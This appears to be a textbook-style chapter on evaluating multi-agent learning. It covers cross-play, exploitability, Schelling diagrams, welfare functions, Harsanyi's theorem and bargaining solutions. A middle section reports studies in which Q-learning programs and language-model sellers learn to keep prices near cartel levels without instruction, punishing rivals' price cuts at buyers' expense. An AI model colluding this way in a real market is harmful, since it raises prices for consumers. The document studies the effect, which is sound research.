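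One remedy is to make agents optimistic, so that they judge each action by the best reward it could bring. Such an agent rates a0 at 11, a1 at 7 and a2 at 6, so it chooses a0. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adds a version of this to a modern algorithm and reports a return of 275 on the repeated game, equivalent to 11 per round over 25 rounds. The three other methods in the comparison scored 150 or 175, equivalent to 6 or 7 per round.

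#### Cross-play

Optimism works in the climbing game because there is only one best cell. The penalty game, another of Claus and Boutilier's games, has two. Here it is with a penalty of −10.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| a1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a2 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

An optimistic agent rates a0 and a2 equally, at 10, and cannot tell which its partner will pick. Claus and Boutilier found that purely optimistic agents did badly here, while agents that also considered their partner's past choices reached one of the best cells every time.

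Even then, success depends on the partner. Suppose one training run settles on (a0, b0) and another on (a2, b2). Both pairs are jointly optimal, but if agent A from the first run plays with agent B from the second, they choose (a0, b2) and each get −10. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that treating a shared-reward game as a single decision problem is correct for a central planner but not for independent learners, because the optimal value does not determine which of several optimal joint actions each agent will choose.

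Cross-play measures this risk by pairing agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) arranges the scores of $S$ runs in an $S \times S$ matrix. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the return when the first agent comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of the other entries. If two of four runs of the penalty game settle on one of the best cells and two on the other, the self-play score is 10. Of the 12 off-diagonal entries, four are 10 and eight are −10, so the cross-play score is about −3.3.

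When the gap between the two scores is small, agents do about as well with strangers as with familiar partners, but they may do badly with both. If all four runs had settled on the poor equilibrium (a1, b1), both scores would be 2, which is worse than the actual self-play score and better than the actual cross-play score. At this penalty, (a1, b1) is the best choice for two strangers who cannot tell the two best cells apart in advance, because guessing between a0 and a2 averages 0. The jointly optimal policy therefore depends on whether the evaluator assumes that the agents trained together.

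Ordinary training does little to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Agents that train together see only the situations that their own jointly adapted policies produce, and a new partner takes them outside those situations, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains. Cross-play between runs of one algorithm can be too easy a test, because the runs share a design and may therefore produce agents that behave similarly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) therefore also pairs its agents with 40 partners from four other training methods, none of which was designed for play with unfamiliar partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* pairs agents from different implementations of the same algorithm.

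Agents trained separately can still develop compatible habits. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent training runs succeeded about as often with partners from other runs as with partners from their own.

### Opposed interests

In a constant-sum game, the agents' expected returns add up to the same number $c$ under every joint policy, so total welfare is $c$ even if the agents play at random. Every joint policy therefore has the highest possible total and is jointly optimal in the default sense. Every joint policy is also Pareto optimal, because one that dominated it would need a total above $c$. This holds for any number of agents and any set of policies.

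Another welfare function, such as the minimum, would still vary. But in a two-agent game of this kind, it would only measure how evenly matched the agents are, so two equally bad chess programs would score as well as two equally good ones.

Evaluators of such games use exploitability instead, which measures how much agents could gain by switching to the best possible reply. For a joint policy $\pi$, let $\pi_{-i}$ stand for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The sum of the possible gains is

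$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\right],$$

and exploitability is commonly this sum divided by the number of agents. It is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If two agents each play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, both have an expected payoff of 0. An opponent that always played paper would beat either agent half the time and lose a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Always playing rock or always playing scissors would do worse, so the pair's exploitability is 0.25. Two agents that always play rock also have expected payoffs of 0, but their exploitability is 1. For two agents that choose uniformly at random, exploitability is 0.

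Low exploitability guarantees how well an agent does against strong opponents, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent takes advantage of weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy averages 0 against an agent that always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. The guarantee also holds only for two agents, because with three, two can change their policies together at the third's expense, even from an equilibrium.

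Outside constant-sum games, exploitability cannot replace the welfare criteria, because it is zero both for mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and for (a1, b1) in the climbing game.

### Competition that affects outsiders

Firms selling similar products have mixed interests. They compete for customers, but their profits do not add up to a constant. If they all raise their prices, they can all earn more, with the extra money coming from buyers. The three criteria are therefore informative again, but they score firms highly for acting as a cartel.

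Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning algorithms would find this out by themselves. Two Q-learning programs each set the price of one product, round after round. A standard economic formula, logit demand, determined how much each sold:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}.$$

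Here $p_i$ is the price of product $i$, $a$ is product quality, $\mu$ reflects how different the products are, and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying neither. In the main experiments, $a = 2$, $\mu = 0.25$, $a_0 = 0$, and each unit cost 1 to supply. Each program chose among 15 prices, based its choice only on the previous round's prices, and had a discount factor of 0.95. Neither program was instructed to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

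Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. To score the result, the researchers rescaled average profit per firm:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

In this formula $\pi$ stands for profit, not policy. $\pi^N$ is profit at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and $\pi^M$ is profit if one monopolist set both prices. So $\Delta$ is the sellers' normalised welfare, with 0 for the one-round equilibrium and 1 for a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, $\Delta$ averaged between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

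The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival lowered its price in the next round, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit. When the researchers set the discount factor to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profit, $\Delta$ fell to 16%, which supports the view that the threat of retaliation kept prices up.

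Measuring exploitability would not have revealed the problem. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing best replies to each other, and on average a program lost only 0.2% by not playing a best reply. Calvano and colleagues conclude that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting the programs after training.

Not all learning algorithms end up this way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven "standard" learning algorithms in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had competitive prices. Several of the seven algorithms differ from Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, so the market and the learning rule may both explain the different result.

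#### Language models as sellers

Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which was an obvious reason to doubt that their result mattered in practice. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two of them in plain words to maximise long-run profit, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions considerably changed how far prices rose. The 2026 version of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

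Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market and varied which language models ran them. The models were inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. Each of 11 combinations had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The sellers saw recent prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula, and could not communicate. Lee also measured consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay:

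$$\mu \log\left(\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}\right).$$

The table gives averages per round over the last 50 rounds, along with the two reference outcomes. The last column adds the sellers' profits to the buyers' surplus.

| Market | Δ | Sellers' profits | Buyers' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 0 | 0.326 | 1.020 | 1.346 |
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 0.24 | 0.439 | 0.861 | 1.300 |
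| Four Claude sellers | 0.79 | 0.706 | 0.499 | 1.205 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.764 | 0.353 | 1.117 |
| Perfect cartel | 1 | 0.804 | 0.360 | 1.164 |
| Four GPT sellers | −0.15 | 0.255 | 0.290 | 0.545 |

If the payoff vector includes only the sellers, the perfect cartel has the highest total and dominates the one-round equilibrium, since each seller's profit rises from 0.08 to 0.20. The mixed Gemini and Claude market is then close to ideal. If the vector also includes the buyers as a fifth entry, neither outcome dominates the other, because the sellers gain 0.478 and the buyers lose 0.660 in moving from the equilibrium to the cartel. The equilibrium therefore has the higher total. Including the buyers also lowers the planner's optimal price from 2.05 to 1.00, which equals cost and gives a total payoff of 1.348.

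The GPT sellers, by contrast, charged an average price of 2.62, which was so high that many buyers bought nothing. Both the buyers and the sellers as a group were worse off than at the one-round equilibrium. Lee points out that an evaluator who saw only the profit score of −0.15 could mistake this outcome for vigorous competition.

A high total for the sellers also doesn't show how they divide it. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's higher opening price helped keep prices up, but the DeepSeek sellers settled at prices six cents lower on average and earned more. Calculated separately, $\Delta$ was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek.

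These results depend on the set-up as well as the model. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they were given the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. When the models were given summaries instead and updated a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 rounds, pairs of them moved towards competitive prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a theoretical reason that collusion may break down. If sellers differ in patience, the less patient one has more to gain from undercutting.

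These criteria are still valid for the agents they cover. But anyone who reports that a group of agents reached a Pareto-optimal or jointly optimal outcome should say who was in the group and who else the outcome affected.

### Mixed motives and the Schelling diagram

For the sellers, the pricing game is a social dilemma in which keeping prices high counts as cooperation. A Schelling diagram shows this by plotting the payoffs of cooperating and defecting against the number of other cooperators. If each seller in Lee's four-seller market can charge only 2.05 (cooperating) or 1.50 (defecting), the demand formula gives these points.

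| Other sellers at 2.05 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from charging 2.05 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.201 |
| Profit from charging 1.50 | 0.121 | 0.154 | 0.212 | 0.342 |

Each seller gets 0.201 if all cooperate (the right end of the cooperation line) and 0.121 if all defect (the left end of the defection line), so the sellers have something to gain from cooperating together. But the defection line is higher at every position, so the game has both fear and greed, and a seller in a single round should always cut its price, whatever the others do. This is a four-agent prisoner's dilemma. (Buyers would prefer that the sellers fail to solve it: their surplus is 0.855 if all four charge 1.50 and 0.360 if all four charge 2.05.)

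When the lines cross, the diagram also shows where a group is likely to settle. Here is an invented game for five agents.

| Other agents cooperating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

An agent does better by cooperating when at most one other agent cooperates, and by defecting when two or more others do. The equilibria without randomisation therefore have exactly two cooperators. Each cooperator has one other agent cooperating and gets 3, but would get 2 by defecting. Each defector has two others cooperating and gets 5, but would get 4 by cooperating.

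The group's total comes from the same table, but from two different columns. With $k$ cooperators, each of them sees $k - 1$ others cooperating, while each defector sees $k$. Two cooperators and three defectors therefore get $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 5 = 21$ between them. The full list is:

| Number of cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0 | 9 | 21 | 26 | 28 | 25 |

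The game meets all the conditions for a social dilemma, yet total welfare is highest when one of the five agents defects. Full cooperation is not Pareto optimal, because the fifth cooperator gives up 3 and adds nothing to what the other four receive. An evaluator who measured welfare by the rate of cooperation would wrongly rank five cooperators above four.

If the lines cross the other way, with defection better on the left and cooperation better on the right, the crossing is a tipping point. As in Stag Hunt, both universal defection and universal cooperation are equilibria, and where learners end up depends on how many cooperate early on.

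To draw a Schelling diagram for a Markov game, the evaluator first has to obtain cooperative and defecting policies and then run them together in every proportion, as Guo and colleagues do to check the environments in SocialJax. The diagram's reliability depends on those policies. It plots averages, so it can hide a cooperator who does much worse than the rest, and it has no line for an agent that cooperates only with those who cooperate in return. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues behaved roughly this way. An evaluator using a diagram of single-round prices would have predicted price cuts, because the diagram leaves out the retaliation that made them unprofitable.

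## Choosing a welfare function when agents gain unequally

Most mixed-motive games have many Pareto-optimal outcomes, and an evaluator needs a welfare function to choose between them. Suppose two agents can get only (9, 1), (6, 3) or (4, 4) by cooperating, and each gets 0 otherwise. All three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but common welfare functions rank different ones first.

| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Product of gains | Equality (1 − Gini) |
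|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 6, 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 0.83 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 |

An evaluator can check whether the choice of function matters by computing the best outcome under each. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) calls a problem non-degenerate if no single allocation is best under every welfare function on the list. The three outcomes above form such a problem.

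### The sum and the minimum

The sum, $\sum_i V_i$, is easy to train on because adding the agents' rewards at every step produces a single reward that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. But the sum doesn't depend on how the total is divided among the agents. With ten agents, it is higher when one gets 101 and the other nine get nothing than when all ten get 10.

The minimum, $\min_i V_i$, scores an outcome by its worst-off agent. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this objective as Rawlsian maximin, after the philosopher John Rawls. Its appeal is that a minimum of 4, for example, guarantees every agent at least 4. Its drawback is that it gives no weight to the other agents' returns, so it ranks ten agents with 1.1 each above a group in which one agent gets 1 and nine get 100.

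Maximising the minimum can also select a dominated outcome. If the options are (1, 1) and (1, 5), the minimum is 1 either way, so an optimiser may return (1, 1) even though the second agent could have had 4 more at no cost to the first. (Any outcome that maximises the minimum is at least weakly Pareto optimal, since an outcome better for every agent would have a higher minimum.)

The usual fix is leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off agents. The evaluator sorts each payoff vector from lowest to highest and compares the vectors entry by entry until two entries differ. Here (1, 1) and (1, 5) tie on the first entry, so leximin selects (1, 5) for its higher second entry. Leximin never selects a dominated outcome, because the sorted payoffs of the dominating outcome are at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. But it still gives the worst-off agent absolute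 priority, and it produces a ranking instead of a number that one could plot during training.

### The product of gains

The Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between two parties, multiplies the agents' gains over a disagreement point:

$$N(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

Here $d_i$ is what agent $i$ gets if the agents fail to agree. With two agents, the product rises whenever one agent's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Moving from (9, 1) to (6, 3) triples the second agent's gain and cuts the first agent's by a third, so the product doubles. Moving on to (4, 4) multiplies the second agent's gain by 4/3 and the first agent's by 2/3, so the product falls.

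*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this kind of score to evaluate trained negotiators against human participants, because it favours Pareto-efficient deals and balances the two sides' gains.

The product of gains can misrank outcomes when agents lose by cooperating. Gains of −2 and −3 multiply to 6, while gains of 1 and 2 multiply to only 2. An evaluator therefore has to exclude outcomes in which any agent falls below its disagreement payoff. Zero gains are also a problem, because (0, 100) scores the same as (0, 0). Even in a large group, one agent with no gain makes the product zero, however the others did.

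The choice of disagreement point can matter as much as the choice of function. If two agents divide 10 units and get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is highest at (5, 5). If the first agent would get 6 without a deal, the product is highest at (8, 2), because the agents split only the 4 units that the deal adds. This plausibly predicts what a bargainer with a good fallback could get, but some evaluators would not call it fair. A learning environment may have no obvious fallback, so the evaluator has to decide whether $d$ is the payoffs from mutual defection, random play or something else.

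### Reporting equality beside the total

Another approach keeps the sum and reports an equality score next to it. The most common score is based on the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between pairs of agents, divided by twice the mean:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |V_i - V_j|}{2n^2\,\bar V}, \qquad \text{equality} = 1 - G.$$

$G$ is 0 when all agents get the same amount. If one agent gets everything, $G$ is $(n-1)/n$, which is only 0.5 with two agents. Because this maximum depends on $n$, equality scores for groups of different sizes are not comparable without an adjustment.

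Reporting both numbers lets readers see the trade-off and apply their own judgement. People do care about equality. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* cites experiments in which inequality strongly affected which allocations participants considered fair. But the equality score is misleading by itself because it can fall when one agent gains and nobody loses. For example, it is 1 for (1, 1) but 0.67 for (1, 5). It can also fall outside the range 0 to 1 when returns can be negative. For (−1, 2), $G$ is 1.5 and equality is −0.5.

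Some evaluators multiply the two numbers to get a ranking. For non-negative returns the result is simpler than it looks. With two agents,

$$(V_1 + V_2)(1 - G) = 1.5 \times \text{the lower return} + 0.5 \times \text{the higher return}.$$

With $n$ agents, the weights fall in equal steps from $(2n-1)/n$ for the worst-off to $1/n$ for the best-off. All the weights are positive, so a dominated outcome never scores higher than the one that dominates it. An agent may still end up with nothing, because (0, 17) scores 8.5 and (4, 4) scores only 8.

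That guarantee no longer holds if the two factors measure different things. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models assign questions to 12 smaller models. They scored each assigning model by multiplying $1 - G$, computed from the number of questions each smaller model got, by the group's correct answers per unit of cost. The table compares the best-scoring model with three simple rules.

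| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random recipient | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |

Random allocation scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues multiplied equality by efficiency to reward a balance between them, but the rule that concentrated tasks on the most efficient recipients scored higher than every model. Showing the equality and efficiency scores separately makes clear how this happened.

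### When the agents' payoffs are in different units

Summing returns counts one unit of the first agent's return as equal to one unit of the second's, so the ranking of outcomes can depend on how each agent's payoffs are scaled. For example, the outcome (6, 1) has a higher total than (3, 3), 7 compared with 6. Multiplying the second agent's payoffs by 3 changes the totals to 9 and 12, which reverses the ranking.

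| | (6, 1) | (3, 3) | Rescaled: (6, 3) | Rescaled: (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Product of gains, $d = (0, 0)$ | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Equality (1 − Gini) | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The first outcome has the higher sum before the change and the lower sum after it, and the ranking by equality score also reverses. The second outcome has the higher minimum before the change, but the two minimums are equal after it. Multiplying by 4 instead of 3 would give the first outcome the higher minimum. The ranking by product stays the same because the change multiplies every outcome's product by 3. Neither outcome dominates the other before or after the change.

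Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best for it or which joint policies are equilibria. An evaluator therefore cannot infer the right units from the agents' behavior. Economists have the same difficulty with people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that economists can analyze Pareto optimality without comparing utility between individuals, but need such comparisons to address equality and distribution.

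Shifting the zero point of an agent's payoffs can also change some rankings. Adding 10 to all of the second agent's payoffs adds 10 to every sum, so the ranking by sum stays the same. But the minimums change from 1 and 3 to 6 and 3, which reverses the ranking by minimum. The Nash product keeps its ranking only if the evaluator also adds 10 to the second agent's disagreement payoff.

The Nash product's insensitivity to units is useful when the units are arbitrary, but it loses information when agents share a meaningful unit. In Cleanup and Harvest, every agent gets 1 for an apple, and the pricing programs all earned profits in the same currency. An evaluator may have good reason to compare such payoffs directly, although an apple could still matter more to an agent that has none.

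### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up payoffs in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem has three stated assumptions:

1. Each individual's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, so that a gamble is worth the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.
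2. The ranking of gambles for the group as a whole follows expected utility theory too.
3. If a gamble is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

The conclusion is that the group's value must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof with fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, but it works equally well with payoffs. Let $a$ and $b$ be the utilities of two agents, each scaled from 0 (the agent's worst outcome) to 1 (its best), and let $F(a, b)$ be the group's value, with $F(0,0) = 0$.

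Consider two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. One gives $(a, b)$ on heads and $(0, 0)$ on tails. The other gives $(a, 0)$ on heads and $(0, b)$ on tails. In both, the first agent has an even chance of $a$ and the second has an even chance of $b$. The gambles are equally good for each agent, so by the third assumption they are equally good for the group. By the second assumption the group's value for each gamble is an average, so

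$$\tfrac12 F(a,b) + \tfrac12 F(0,0) = \tfrac12 F(a,0) + \tfrac12 F(0,b),$$

and therefore $F(a,b) = F(a,0) + F(0,b)$. Next, a certain payoff of $a$ is exactly as good for the first agent as a gamble that pays 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise. If the second agent gets 0 throughout, the group's value must match, which gives $F(a,0) = a\,F(1,0)$. The same reasoning applies to the second agent, so

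$$F(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b, \qquad w_1 = F(1,0), \quad w_2 = F(0,1).$$

The proof also assumes that the individuals' outcomes can occur in any combination, an assumption Harsanyi left unstated in 1955. Many games violate it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, no outcome gives one agent 3 and the other 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless in ethics, because a moral theory can consider outcomes that are merely possible in principle. They add that the theorem holds without it, but the weights may then not be unique.

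Maximising a positively weighted sum yields a Pareto-optimal outcome, but that earlier result left open whether to use such a sum at all. Harsanyi's argument is stronger, because anyone who accepts its assumptions must rank all gambles by a weighted sum with one fixed set of weights. Someone who prefers to rank by the minimum payoff must reject an assumption. If the minimum is taken over expected payoffs, a fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 0.5 although both possible results score 0, which violates the second assumption. If the minimum is taken after the toss and then averaged, the toss scores 0 and a certain (0.1, 0.1) scores higher, although both agents expect more from the toss, which violates the third.

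Both assumptions have critics. Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles, because everyone can find a gamble attractive beforehand even though it is sure to end unequally. Others reject the use of expected utility theory for the group. They may think, for instance, that tossing a fair coin for a single prize is better than giving it to one person outright.

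#### Where the weights come from

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine the weights. In the formula, $w_1$ is the value to the group of giving the first agent its best outcome and the second agent its worst, which is the sort of judgement an evaluator wanted help with. The outcome (6, 1) has a higher weighted sum than (3, 3) if $3w_1 > 2w_2$. Equal weights therefore rank (6, 1) higher, and doubling the second agent's weight ranks (3, 3) higher. Both sets of weights satisfy every assumption. If someone multiplies the second agent's payoffs by 3, dividing $w_2$ by 3 restores the original ranking, but the theorem provides no basis for choosing the original $w_2$.

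Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against a different criticism but accepts that his theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that adding a principle of impartiality can yield the unweighted form. If swapping two individuals' levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse, the sum must measure everyone's utility on the same scale. But the principle makes sense only if one can already tell when two individuals are equally well off, so it cannot solve the problem of units.

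The criticism that Greaves rejects comes from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who objected that a number describing someone's choices between gambles need not measure that person's well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one with 10 and one with 0 have 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words. Assigning utilities to reinforcement learners is less controversial, because designers train them to maximise expected return, which makes return their utility by construction. This does not settle whether that return measures anything worth adding up.

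### Two bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory takes another route. It lists properties that a fair method of choosing an agreement should have and works out which method has them all. Nash's method requires four, and assumes that the agents can mix outcomes with a shared coin:

1. Pareto optimality: the chosen agreement is not dominated.
2. Symmetry: if the available payoffs and the disagreement point are the same from both agents' positions, both gain equally.
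3. Invariance to units: changing the unit or zero point of an agent's payoffs does not change the chosen agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that were not chosen does not change the choice.

Only maximising the Nash product satisfies all four axioms. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the fourth axiom with monotonicity and proved that the new set also singles out one solution. Monotonicity roughly means that if one agent's best attainable payoff is unchanged, and the other agent can now get at least as much as before for every payoff the first might receive, the other agent should not end up worse off.

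The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible gain. If $M_i$ is the most agent $i$ could get in any agreement that leaves neither agent below its disagreement payoff, the solution is the Pareto-optimal point where

$$\frac{V_1 - d_1}{M_1 - d_1} = \frac{V_2 - d_2}{M_2 - d_2}.$$

Suppose that both agents get 0 without a deal, and that they can reach (0, 10), (10, 7), (10, 0) and any mixture of these outcomes and (0, 0). The Pareto frontier is the straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 7). Between those two points, the first agent gains 10 and the second loses 3. The product of their payoffs keeps rising along the line until it reaches 70 at (10, 7), which is the Nash solution. There the first agent gets 100% of its best possible payoff and the second gets 70%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (7.7, 7.7), where both agents get about 77% of their best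 possible payoffs and the product is about 59.

The same example shows why someone might want monotonicity. Suppose the agents could at first reach (7.5, 7.5) instead of (10, 7), along with (0, 10) and (10, 0) as before. Both solutions then select (7.5, 7.5). The change to (10, 7) rules out no earlier outcome, because mixtures of the new options can give both agents at least 7.5. Yet the second agent drops from 7.5 to 7 under the Nash solution, while both agents rise to 7.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

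But adding options can still leave an agent worse off under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If the best agreement is (10, 10), which gives each agent the most it can get, both solutions choose it. Adding the option (20, 0) doubles the first agent's best possible payoff and moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (13.3, 6.7), so the second agent loses a third of its payoff. The Nash solution stays at (10, 10). If a rule then forbids agreements that give the first agent more than 13.3, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves again, to (11.4, 8.6). Nash's fourth axiom excludes this second move because the previous choice is still available.

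### Agents trained on different welfare functions

Designers may choose different welfare functions, each supported by a respectable argument, and their agents may then have to interact. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested such interactions in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two agents want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

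| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria and both are Pareto optimal. Bach has the higher sum (5 against 4) and Stravinsky has the higher minimum (2 against 1). Choosing between them with a shared fair coin gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which has the highest Nash product and is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These functions rank the outcomes differently because the game is asymmetric. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin would be best or tied for best under all of them.

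The agents play the game repeatedly. The other asymmetric game is a grid world with two kinds of coins. Agents can pick up a Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one agent more than the other. A Disagreement coin benefits only the agent of its own colour. Always taking Cooperation coins gives the highest total payoff, but an evaluator who cares about equality would let the disadvantaged agent occasionally take a Disagreement coin. For comparison, the researchers included a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, both of which have one obvious way to cooperate.

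The experiments used two training methods. The first, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy on a chosen welfare function and switches to a punishment policy if the other agent defects. Some agents trained on the sum of the agents' rewards, and others on that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The second method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. Each agent accounts for how its update will affect the other agent's next update.

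*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of the work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs for the repeated concert game over 40 training runs of tit-for-tat.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on the sum, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both trained on the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both trained with the inequality penalty, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
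| Both trained with the inequality penalty, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One trained on each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the welfare functions differed, one agent kept choosing Bach and the other Stravinsky, and both got nothing. An evaluator who tested each design only with copies of itself would have rated both excellent. LOLA agents had a milder version of the problem. Separate runs settled on different outcomes, and average payoffs fell from (2.69, 1.34) when paired agents came from the same run to (1.30, 0.70) when they came from different runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs still cooperated.

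To compare games, Stastny and colleagues needed a score that did not presuppose one of the disputed welfare functions. They rescaled each function so that failed cooperation scores 0 and the best possible result scores 1, and took whichever function gave the higher score:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \max_{w} \frac{w(\pi) - w_{\text{fail}}}{w_{\text{best}} - w_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Here $w$ ranges over the welfare functions in the experiment, $w_{\text{fail}}$ is the value of $w$ when cooperation fails, and $w_{\text{best}}$ is the highest value of $w$ any joint policy reaches. Both (4, 1) and (2, 2) can therefore get the maximum score, while (0, 0) scores zero. By this measure, agents from different runs did slightly worse in the asymmetric games when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they did not.

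Stastny and colleagues sharpened this contrast by discarding runs of the concert game in which agents trained on the sum settled on (2, 2), and by tuning the training settings for good results within runs. In the asymmetric coin game, LOLA mostly produced fairly egalitarian policies, so the groups labelled as having different welfare functions differed little and had little extra trouble with each other. The experiments show how much agents can lose from a real disagreement, but they do not measure how often one would occur.

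#### A remedy and its cost

The proposed remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the other agent appears to be following another function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits no function in the set. This matters in the coin game, where the original tit-for-tat agents mistook some of the other agent's attempts at fairness for defection and punished them. In the repeated concert game, the modified agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no function in common.

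However, flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts both welfare functions ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The draft illustrates this with agents that announce the sets of welfare functions they accept and choose at random from the overlap. If both announce both functions, they average about (3, 1.5). The first agent can do better by announcing only the sum, which yields (4, 1), and the second by announcing only the inequality-averse function, which yields (2, 2). If each announces only its preferred function, the sets do not overlap, and the agents fall back on a default worth (1.0, 0.3).

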